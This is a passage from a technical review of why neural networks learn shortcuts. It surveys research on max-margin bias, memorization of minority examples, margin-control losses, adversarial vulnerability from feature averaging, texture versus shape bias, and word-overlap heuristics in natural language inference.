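At 90%, the two-layer networks also learned the shortcut first. Their accuracy on the adversarial test set fell close to zero, then rose after between a few hundred and more than 10,000 epochs. For nearly all the one-layer networks, accuracy stayed near zero for all 15,000 epochs.

The proposed explanation is *shortcut saturation*. Once the shortcut saturates, the minority examples dominate the gradient, and a network with enough capacity reorganizes around the true rule. In the successful two-layer networks, attention did shift away from the largest integer. At the end of training, the two-head version gave that integer 22% of its attention in successful runs and 62% in unsuccessful ones.

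The minority can become dominant even while the shortcut suppresses learning of the core feature. In the earlier table, the minority's loss weight rises from 0.05 to 0.09 as the shortcut develops, while the total weight falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The minority gains influence relative to the majority, but the total signal for the core feature is weaker than it would be without a shortcut. Saturation can therefore explain why a network eventually moves away from the shortcut, but it cannot by itself explain why a network would do better with a shortcut than without one.

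The gradient measurements do not settle the matter either. At 90%, the gradient on adversarial examples was 8.8 times as large as on shortcut-consistent ones in the one-layer, one-head networks, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head networks. But any network that has converged on the shortcut should have a ratio of about 9. Training stops changing the weights when the gradients from the two groups cancel, and with nine shortcut-consistent examples for every adversarial one, the average gradient on adversarial examples must then be nine times as large and point the opposite way. The one-layer networks fit this description almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of −0.98 between their two gradients, where −1 means exactly opposite. The higher ratio in the two-layer networks was measured at the end of training, after most of them had learned the true rule, so it may be a result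 of their having learned it.

The networks also benefited from shortcuts too weak to bring the loss near zero on their own. In one variant, the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut is the remainder when the first integer is divided by three. An uninformative shortcut matches the label a third of the time, and no two-layer network succeeded at that rate. When the shortcut matched the label only 15% of the time, 93% of the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded. A network that used only the first integer could then rule out one answer correctly 85% of the time, but it would choose the right answer at most about 43% of the time, and its loss would stay far above zero.

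The shortcut may instead be the first step of a staircase, an explanation that fits these results at least as well. The largest or first integer is one of the numbers in the sum, and a network that learns the shortcut must compute whether an integer is odd or even, which the true rule also requires. When their attention tracked the size of the integers most closely, the two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90% already strongly encoded whether integers were odd or even (a rank correlation of 0.80, out of a possible 0.87). At 50%, the corresponding figure was 0.29. In the data used by LaBonte and Muthukumar and by Qiu and colleagues, the shortcut shares no coordinates with the core feature, so learning it gives no such help. An experiment in which the shortcut is an extra integer outside the sum could separate the two explanations.

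Whether imbalance is needed also depends on the baseline task. On an easier version with integers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio, including 50%.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* presents its mechanism as a correlation and leaves direct interventions to future work. Its measure of success also counts networks that find the true rule and then lose it. With weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to near-shortcut performance. The advantage of depth is less general than the effect of imbalance. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest integer after division by three, one-layer, one-head networks succeeded in up to 50% of runs, compared with at most 27% for any two-layer network. The researchers have no explanation for this reversal.

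## Why the shortcut remains when the core feature would fit all the data

In Waterbirds, the bird determines every label, so a network could fit the whole training set without using the background. One explanation for why networks still use the background is that training tends towards the weights with the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among those that fit the training data. A shortcut plus a few memorized exceptions can need a smaller norm than the core feature does. On this account, training favours simple features only because they usually need small weights.

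Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that linear models have this tendency. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss turns its weights towards the *max-margin classifier*, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1.

### The cost of memorizing exceptions

Suppose the core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals 5y on majority examples and −5y on minority examples. Each minority example also contains a noise pattern of length 10 that appears in no other example.

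A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1. One that uses only the spurious feature needs a weight of 0.2, so its squared norm is 0.04, but it gives each minority example a margin of −1. Raising that margin to +1 requires a further weight of 0.2 along the example's private direction, which adds another 0.04 to the squared norm. With k minority examples, the shortcut classifier has a squared norm of 0.04(k + 1), which is smaller than the core classifier's when k is at most 23.

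The true minimizer mixes the two strategies. Let s be the part of the majority's margin that comes from the spurious feature, and assume that the majority is too large to be worth memorizing. The squared norm is then

(1 − s)² + 0.04(k + 1)s²,

which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + 0.04(k + 1)). This gives 0.81 for 5 minority examples, 0.51 for 23 and 0.20 for 100. Memorized noise does not help on a new minority example, whose margin is 1 − 2s. The mixed classifier therefore gets new minority examples wrong in exactly the cases where the pure shortcut is cheaper.

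The core and spurious features each need only one threshold, so they are equally simple when measured by the number of linear pieces. The network relies on the spurious feature because that feature is larger and has few exceptions. If both features had scale 1, the core feature would never be at a disadvantage.

### Geometric skew

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks that exclude the more obvious reasons for failure. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution at training and test. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, has its own coordinate, and is independent of the core feature given the label.

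In the simplest such task, the core feature is ±1 and the spurious feature is ±B. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label, because any weight on it lowers the margin of the majority or the minority group. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to produce a shortcut.

Unlike these four points, natural images of the same class vary. Nagarajan and colleagues passed handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units and fitted max-margin classifiers that separated 0–4 from 5–9. The norm of the classifier's weights grew with the number of training images. Fitting only the minority images therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set, a gap the researchers call a *geometric skew*. A classifier can keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the digit's pixels for the few remaining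 images.

Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority divided by the norm needed to fit everything, using core features only. For B = 1, their theorem bounds the weight on the spurious feature:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by 2w_sp, so an example with a margin of 1 changes class if w_sp exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this when r is below 1/16. For r = 0.5, the theorem allows any w_sp from −0.41 to 1, so it doesn't determine whether the example changes class.

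The theorem relies on the observation that the norm grows. The researchers suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they do not prove it. They also extend the argument informally to neural networks. In one test, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, keeping tint uncorrelated with the label. When every test image was green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by 20% or more. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. An explanation based on a simple, visible shortcut would not have predicted this failure.

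### Statistical skew

Gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier only after unlimited training. In the four-point task, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight on the spurious feature persisted in real training long after it should have faded, and was larger when the correlation was stronger. They call this a *statistical skew*.

Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the average gradient increases the spurious feature's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in the majority group. As the loss falls, the gradients that could reduce this weight also shrink. The researchers proved that the spurious feature's contribution, relative to the core feature's, declines only as 1/log t, where t is training time, and more slowly for larger p.

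For p = 0.9, the spurious feature's contribution settles at about 1.1, the same limit as for the retained shortcuts in the previous section, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing like log t. Reducing the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core one from 0.24 to 0.10 takes about 600 times as much training. The remaining weight on the spurious feature becomes harmful if that feature is larger or the core feature is weaker at test time.

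To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Repetition adds no new points, so it changes neither the max-margin classifier nor the simplicity of any feature. Yet a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 were both more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature when the training set was unbalanced. Neither the norm of the final solution nor simplicity alone can explain this difference.

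### Larger models, reweighting and subsampling

If a model can keep a shortcut by memorizing the exceptions to it, models with more capacity to memorize should rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by making models larger than needed to fit all the training data. They also *reweighted* the loss so that each group counted equally, which removes the shortcut's advantage in average loss.

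On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet10 did not fit all the training data and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The widest ones fitted all of it but scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on random features computed from a pretrained network's output. The best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, compared with at most 57.6% for models large enough to fit every training image. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. These results used reweighting; without it, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

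The max-margin classifier explains why reweighting stops working. It depends only on the requirement that every example have a margin of at least 1. Multiplying an example's loss by ten does not change that requirement, but removing majority examples does. In the opening example, if the two groups are the same size and every example has a private noise direction, the best spurious weight is zero, because reversing its sign would not change the weight norm needed to meet the margins.

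Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about 10 percentage points better than the small reweighted network trained on all the data. The failure of reweighting where subsampling succeeds is more specific evidence for memorization than the benefit of balanced data, which any account predicts.

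Their theorem compares the same two strategies as the opening example, but with a noisy core feature. A classifier that uses the shortcut must memorize only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorize every example in which noise makes that feature misleading, and these are a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Under the theorem's conditions, the max-margin classifier with enough noise features has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, while a reweighted model without noise features can exceed three quarters. The conditions require at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 times as many majority examples, which means at least 200,000 majority examples.

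The theorem therefore does not cover a core feature that would fit all the data. Sagawa and colleagues mention the case of an accurate core feature that needs a large norm and leave it to future work.

### Perfect core features and uniform margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved that a shortcut can win against a perfect core feature in a linear model, even one with fewer weights than training examples. Their inputs are

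x = [B·z, y, δ],

where z agrees with the label y with probability ρ and δ is a vector of random noise. For large enough n, and with k minority examples among the n, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k). Here d is the input dimension, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%.

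The proof builds a classifier that adds up the noise vectors of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label. This raises the margin of each minority example by about d but changes the margins of majority examples only by an amount that grows as √d. In high dimensions, the classifier can therefore fit the minority examples while still fitting the majority.

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model with B = 10, d = 300, ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 examples. It fitted the training data perfectly, but even after 50,000 epochs its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. They attribute this to the max-margin bias, but their theorem may not cover the experiment, because with about 100 minority examples its condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The core feature alone would also fit the data with a squared weight norm of 1. The noise vectors have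 a length of about 17, so fitting the data with the shortcut and noise instead would take a squared norm of about 1.35, even if those vectors were orthogonal. Slow convergence may therefore be part of the explanation, as in the statistical skew.

Puli and colleagues' remedy is to make all output margins equal. A shortcut raises margins on the majority and lowers them on the minority, so a classifier that relies on it cannot easily give every example the same margin. They proved that if d < n in their linear task, the only classifier with equal positive margins uses the core feature alone.

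They tested four *margin-control* losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise:

- The damped loss multiplies the margin m by 1 − σ(m/T) before computing cross-entropy, where σ is the logistic function and T is a constant. This loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- The stitched loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin u, after which it treats a margin m as 2u − m.
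- The logarithmic penalty adds λ·log(1 + f(x)²) to cross-entropy.
- Spectral decoupling adds λ·f(x)².

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. The first number in each pair comes from settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second from settings chosen without them. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast infer the groups from a first model's behaviour.

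| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
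| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The margin-control losses always did better than ordinary training, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods on every dataset. But ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA changed by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to margin control.

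These gains may not come from uniform margins. The networks had more weights than training examples, so many solutions give equal margins, including ones that use the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Limiting the logits should also reduce gradient starvation, which could also explain the gains. The linear task is clearer evidence for the uniform-margin explanation, because spectral decoupling works there even though an assumption behind the analysis in *Gradient Starvation* does not hold.

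### Weight penalties and effective regularization

A preference for small weights can produce a shortcut even when there is nothing to memorize. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression with a *ridge* penalty, which adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss. The label depends on the core feature plus noise, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replaced the core feature with an independent draw and computed the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious feature.

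Without a penalty on the weights, and with enough data for a unique solution, the model's expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. With a penalty, the model spreads its weight over both features. In a simple example, the label equals the core feature, and the core and spurious features are each ±1 and agree 90% of the time. With unlimited data and a penalty of 1, the core feature contributes 0.40 to the prediction and the spurious one 0.24. If the spurious feature is five times as large, the core feature contributes 0.28 and the spurious one 0.56.

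Bombari and Mondelli measure a spurious feature's simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which is large when the feature varies mainly along a few directions. Their upper bound on reliance increases with this eigenvalue. They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. The more evenly they spread the background's variation across its directions, the less the model relied on the background. They divided the eigenvalue by the total variance, so the size of the background does not explain the trend.

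They also proved that, with enough data relative to the dimension, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and rises with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by performance on held-out data similar to the training data therefore selects a model that uses the spurious feature to some extent.

Their second theorem concerns a wide network whose hidden layer is random and fixed. If the number p of hidden units grows fast enough relative to the number n of examples, the network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

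λ̃ = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p),

where each feature has d coordinates, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃² the nonlinear part. The first term remains even when λ = 0. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, it is about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the network relied on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty. With a nearly linear activation it is about 0.005, and reliance almost disappeared.

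The proof connects this result to memorization. In a wide network, the nonlinear part gives each training example a component shared with almost no other example, like the private noise directions in the opening example. The network can use these components to fit whatever the linear part does not. But the nonlinearity has no other effect on predictions in this regime, so the theorem cannot describe a nonlinear core feature such as the shape of a bird.

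### Separating norm from simplicity

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. This is too strong for some versions of the claim, because Morwani and colleagues derived the neglect of nonlinear features from the largest output margin, which is a property of the fully trained network. In their theorem, simplicity and norm are parts of the same explanation.

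Varying the size of the features while holding their complexity fixed can separate the two accounts. The norm account predicts a preference for the larger feature, whereas the account based on counting linear pieces predicts no preference. In their amplification experiments, Hermann and colleagues found that nonlinear networks preferred the larger feature.

Varying complexity while holding size fixed is less decisive, because complex features can require a larger norm even at equal size. In the data used by LaBonte and Muthukumar, every coordinate is ±1. Suppose a network's norm is the sum, over its hidden units, of the absolute output weight times the length of the input weight vector. A two-unit network that reads the shortcut with an output margin of 1 then has a norm of 2, while the four-unit network that computes XOR has a norm of about 2.83. A bias toward simple features and a bias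 toward small norms therefore both predict a preference for the shortcut, at least where it agrees with the label.

However, their training uses fresh examples at every step, so the network has nothing to memorize. A network that classifies every possible input correctly cannot reduce its norm by using the shortcut, because the shortcut helps on the majority exactly as much as it hurts on the minority. Their theorem shows that the network can still rely on the shortcut when training stops. The slower learning of XOR can explain this reliance, but the norm of the best final solution cannot.

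A more direct test would enlarge a complex core feature until it needs a smaller norm than a simple shortcut, and then train the network for a long time. The norm account predicts that the network will switch to the core feature, while a preference for simplicity in itself predicts that it will not. The theorem of Shah and colleagues cannot be used to test these predictions because it covers only a short training time.

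## Adversarial vulnerability

A network that relies on only one of many available features may be easy to attack, because an attacker has to change only that feature. Shah and colleagues make this argument with their slab data, in which each of the d coordinates determines the label. If a classifier averaged the predictions of d rules, one per coordinate, an attacker would have to push about half the coordinates across a threshold to change its answer. Moving n coordinates by an amount a each takes a perturbation of length a√n, so the length needed grows as √d. The length needed to fool a network that uses only the linear coordinate does not grow with d.

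In these data, every coordinate can lie at least 0.1 from the nearest threshold. If d = 50 and each coordinate is exactly 0.1 from its nearest threshold, a perturbation needs a length of about 0.5 to reverse the average, but only 0.1 to reverse the linear coordinate.

Shah and colleagues then computed *universal* perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs at once. When the other features were five-slab blocks, 99.6% of the perturbation's length was along the linear coordinate. When the others were seven-slab blocks, 99.9% was along the five-slab coordinate. For the images that stack a digit on a photograph, 99.3% was on the digit. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the slab data had almost the same universal perturbation. Shah and colleagues offer this as one reason why a perturbation made for one model often fools another, since the models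 rely on the same simplest feature.

The concentration on one feature follows almost directly from the shuffling tests, since changing a feature that a network ignores cannot change its output. The agreement between architectures is more informative, though the data contained only one simplest feature they could agree on.

### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training penalizes small input margins, so one might expect it to make a network use more features. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates, with wider gaps in the seven-slab ones. A classifier that used only the five-slab coordinates could withstand perturbations of length up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty coordinates could withstand perturbations of up to about 0.62.

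Networks with 1,000 units per layer, trained against perturbations of up to 0.25, classified both clean and perturbed inputs perfectly. They did so by combining several five-slab coordinates, and shuffling the seven-slab coordinates made no difference. With perturbations of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Widening the networks further did not help.

Adversarial training therefore made the networks use more of the simplest features but no complex ones. Up to 0.25, the simple features were enough. Beyond 0.30 they were not, and the networks learned nothing. The experiment therefore does not show that the networks would have avoided complex features when they needed them.

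On the digit-and-photograph images, Shah and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.3. Three ordinary image networks scored 0.1% accuracy or less under this attack, while adversarially trained ones reached 98% to 99%. The researchers write that the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photographs. The column of results supporting this is labeled as if they had shuffled the photographs, but its values are near 50%, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The values fit the conclusion only if the researchers shuffled the digits instead.

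If the conclusion is right, this result weakens the argument from margins. Both sets of networks relied on the digit alone, yet the ordinary networks were almost completely vulnerable and the other set was almost completely robust. So the ordinary networks' failure at this perturbation size must come from how they used the digit, not from ignoring the photograph. Using the photograph as well could have added at most two percentage points to the robust networks' accuracy.

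A large input margin also does not protect against distribution shift. Suppose the core feature equals the label y and a spurious feature equals 3y throughout the training data. A linear classifier that uses only the core feature has an input margin of 1. The largest possible input margin is √10, about 3.2, and a classifier reaches it by giving the spurious feature three times the weight of the core feature. The spurious feature then supplies 90% of the output margin, and the classifier is wrong whenever that feature reverses. In this example, training for robustness to small perturbations would increase reliance on the spurious feature.

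### Robust networks that training passes over

A robust classifier exists for the slab data, but training does not find it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the same can happen when no feature is simpler than another. Their training set has m nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d, and their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

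To see why, let d = 100, and let each of 100 training inputs have the value 10 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Half the inputs are labeled positive and half negative. The table compares three networks that all give every example an output margin of 1. Vardi and colleagues discuss the first two, and the third is relevant below. Rescaling a unit's input and output weights in opposite directions leaves its output unchanged, so the table gives the smallest squared norm that such rescaling allows.

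| Network | Squared norm of the weights | Perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, each with a negative bias | 204 | 5 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 20 | 1.4 |
| Two units, one for the average of each class | 2.8 | 1 |

In the first network, the bias keeps each unit well below its threshold on every input except its own, so a small perturbation affects only one unit. Without biases, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds, and a perturbation can slightly activate all 50 units of the opposite class, whose contributions add up.

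Training favours the networks lower in the table because their weights are smaller. A weaker version of the max-margin result for linear models applies here. Once such a network fits its training data, *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, turns its weights towards a stationary point of the max-margin problem, though not necessarily towards the solution. Vardi and colleagues proved that, if each class makes up a fixed share of the data, every such stationary point is vulnerable to a perturbation of order √(d/m), although a network exists that withstands perturbations of order √d.

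The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on every training example. It is proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so it depends on the data, not the network. It therefore works on every network of this kind that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width. This gives a second explanation for universal and transferable perturbations that does not require the networks to share a simplest feature.

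The theorem covers only the training examples, and only when the training set is small. The number of examples m can be about a third of the input dimension d if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, but only of order √d/log d if they are random. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments on random inputs with up to d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the predicted labels of all the examples with output margins close to the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made little difference.

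The labels in those experiments were random, so no feature of the inputs could predict the label of a new example, yet the networks were still fragile. A preference for small weights can therefore produce adversarial vulnerability in a network that has only memorized its data, without the network learning simple features in place of complex ones.

### Averages of clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples. Its data form k clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. A network with one unit per cluster can classify new examples correctly, even under perturbations of length √d/8.

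Gradient flow instead leads to networks that also generalize well, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can fool them on almost every new example. This result assumes that each class has a fixed share of the clusters and that the training loss becomes small enough. If the noise is as large as the theorem allows, k can grow about as fast as √d, and when it does, the perturbation is of order d^(1/4).

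This outcome is not inevitable with these data. When the clusters are tight, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example changes its output only under a perturbation of order √d. The trained network is more fragile than the robust one because it responds to more directions near a given input. The robust network responds only to changes along the direction of the input's own cluster, while Frei and colleagues show that the trained network responds to changes along all k cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier does.

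Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, trained only the first layer, started from small weights and assumed exactly orthogonal cluster centres. After a finite number of gradient descent steps, every hidden unit's weights point towards the average of the centres in one class. The resulting network is essentially the third one in the table, and a perturbation of order √(d/k) reduces its accuracy almost to zero.

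The proof requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of order k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1. The researchers found the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, so the averaging probably needs far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

One remedy is to train the network to predict the cluster instead of the class. Li and colleagues proved that each unit then aligns with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. The finer labels alone do not guarantee this, because some networks predict every cluster correctly and are still as fragile as the averaging network. With these labels, however, gradient descent is biased toward the robust solution, so the same training procedure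 can produce a robust or a fragile network depending on the labels.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the activation function. For inputs of length 1, they multiply each ReLU unit's response by

cos^(p−1)(x, w),

where the cosine is that of the angle between the input x and the unit's weights w. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens units that point away from the input. If a unit points towards the average of 25 orthogonal centres, its cosine with each centre is 0.2, so p = 3 cuts its response to 4% of the ReLU response. A unit aligned with a single centre keeps its full response to that cluster.

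Their theorem compares two classifiers for K clusters whose centres have length 1. One averages the centres, and in high dimensions a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K defeats it. The other keeps the centres separate and, with p of at least 2, withstands any perturbation up to slightly less than 0.71 in length, which is half the distance between two centres.

The theorem concerns classifiers constructed by hand. Min and Vidal conjecture that training finds the averaging classifier when p = 1 and the separate one when p is at least 3 but not too large. Li and colleagues proved the p = 1 case in a slightly different setting, with the output weights fixed. The other case, on which the remedy depends, is supported by a partial analysis and experiments.

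### Too few features or too many

*Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the data contain non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. On this account, a network is fragile because it uses features that really are predictive.

Many weak features can produce this kind of fragility. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to 0.03y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. One coordinate predicts the label with 51.2% accuracy, but the sum of all the coordinates predicts it with 99.87% accuracy. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against the label makes inputs from one class statistically indistinguishable from unperturbed inputs from the other. The perturbation has length 6, while a typical input has length about 100.

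No classifier that relied on these coordinates could withstand that attack. A network could become robust only by using a different feature that is harder to perturb, and it would lose accuracy on ordinary inputs if that feature were less predictive. In the slab and cluster data, by contrast, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and the vulnerability comes from training.

Using more features seems to improve robustness on the slab data, while using fewer seems to improve it on the cluster data. This is because the features occur together only in the slab data. Every slab input contains all d features, so a classifier that combines them still has evidence from the others when an attacker changes one. Each cluster input contains only one cluster's pattern, so responding to the other k − 1 patterns adds no evidence about that input and gives the attacker k − 1 more directions to exploit.

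Both diagnoses can therefore be correct, even for the same network. The averaging network is simple when measured by the number of flat pieces in its decision boundary, which is nearly linear, while the robust alternative needs many pieces. But the nearly linear boundary is sensitive to every cluster direction. Li and colleagues suspect that networks trained on real images similarly merge many local, meaningful and fairly robust features into one that is predictive but fragile.

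Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity may also explain why networks prefer non-robust features. This explanation holds only if simple features tend to be fragile, which the definition of simplicity does not require. For example, a linear coordinate with a wide gap between the classes is both simple and robust. In their test of adversarial training, the simpler features were more fragile because they had given those features narrower gaps.

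The accounts differ on whether improving robustness should lower ordinary accuracy. If networks are fragile because they neglect strong features, a method that makes them use those features should improve robustness without lowering accuracy, whereas a trade-off should appear if accuracy depends on fragile features. Spectral decoupling improved robustness on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy on clean images, which fits the first prediction, though the experiment did not establish that the networks had learned more features.

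### What the experiments on photographs show

None of these studies shows that a network trained on natural images is vulnerable because it neglects complex features. In their closest test, Shah and colleagues artificially paired digits with photographs. The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues concern synthetic data.

Some of the evidence for feature averaging comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, who merged the dataset's ten classes into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network, and trained only the new part. They treated the average internal representation of each class as a cluster centre. When they trained with two labels, the weights of each unit pointed about equally towards the centres of all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels they pointed mainly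 towards one.

This result confirms the averaging pattern in the last layers of an image network. However, the layers below had already separated the ten classes, and an adversarial perturbation is applied to the pixels rather than to those representations. The experiment does not show how the network would combine features if it had to learn them from the images.

A second experiment measured robustness directly. The researchers trained ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two or ten labels, on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, where the two labels were odd and even. As the permitted perturbation grew, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under attack than those trained with two. Less averaging could explain this, but ten labels also carry more information than two, which may improve what a network learns in other ways.

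Averaging ten classes would not explain extreme fragility. In Min and Vidal's theorem, ten clusters reduce the perturbation a classifier can withstand from 0.71 to 0.32, a factor of about 2.2. Reducing it to 0.01, or 1% of the length of a cluster centre, would take 10,000 clusters. Photographs may contain that many distinct patterns within each class, but nobody in these studies counted them.

Min and Vidal report that their activation function also made networks much more robust on real datasets. Those networks had only one hidden layer, so the result does not show that the same change would protect the deep networks normally used for photographs.

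## Evidence from natural images, text and large pretrained models

A shortcut found in a real system supports the simplicity explanation only if the model uses the spurious feature, that feature is simpler than the core feature by an independent measure, and the model uses it because it is simpler. Researchers have often shown that models use spurious features in photographs and text, including large pretrained models, by changing the feature and measuring accuracy. They have seldom measured how simple the features are, and most tests of whether simplicity is the cause use artificial cues.

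### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues described the best-known case in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. The preference for texture also appeared in very deep, very wide and very compact networks, and in one trained on a different image collection.

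These results show which cue networks use when cues conflict, but do not rank the cues by simplicity. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture, and found that the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's decoding results from untrained networks, so simplicity does not explain why ImageNet networks would rely on texture. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, affected texture bias much more than the architecture or the training objective did.

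Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that these networks prefer texture to shape. In the style-transfer images, texture covers the background as well as the object, which makes it more available than shape. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which networks classified more by shape as the background texture faded. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% in the shuffling test.

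The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But their two tests were not equally severe. By their own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape signal. A network could also follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still be able to classify images without texture. The ranking of the cues differed in other fields. Networks for medical images relied most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Any account of these preferences must therefore consider which cues are predictive in each kind of data.

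### Word overlap and ease of extraction

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) tested the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This rule wrongly gives "yes" for "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" followed by "The lawyer thanked the judge". Models trained on a standard dataset did badly on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

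Calling word overlap simple reflects an intuition about the task, since a short program can compute it without any grammar. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured how easily a linear classifier could extract such features from a model's internal representation. It used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the representation. Methods meant to reduce reliance on the features made them easier to extract. The ease of extracting a feature from a trained model, like its decodability, is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

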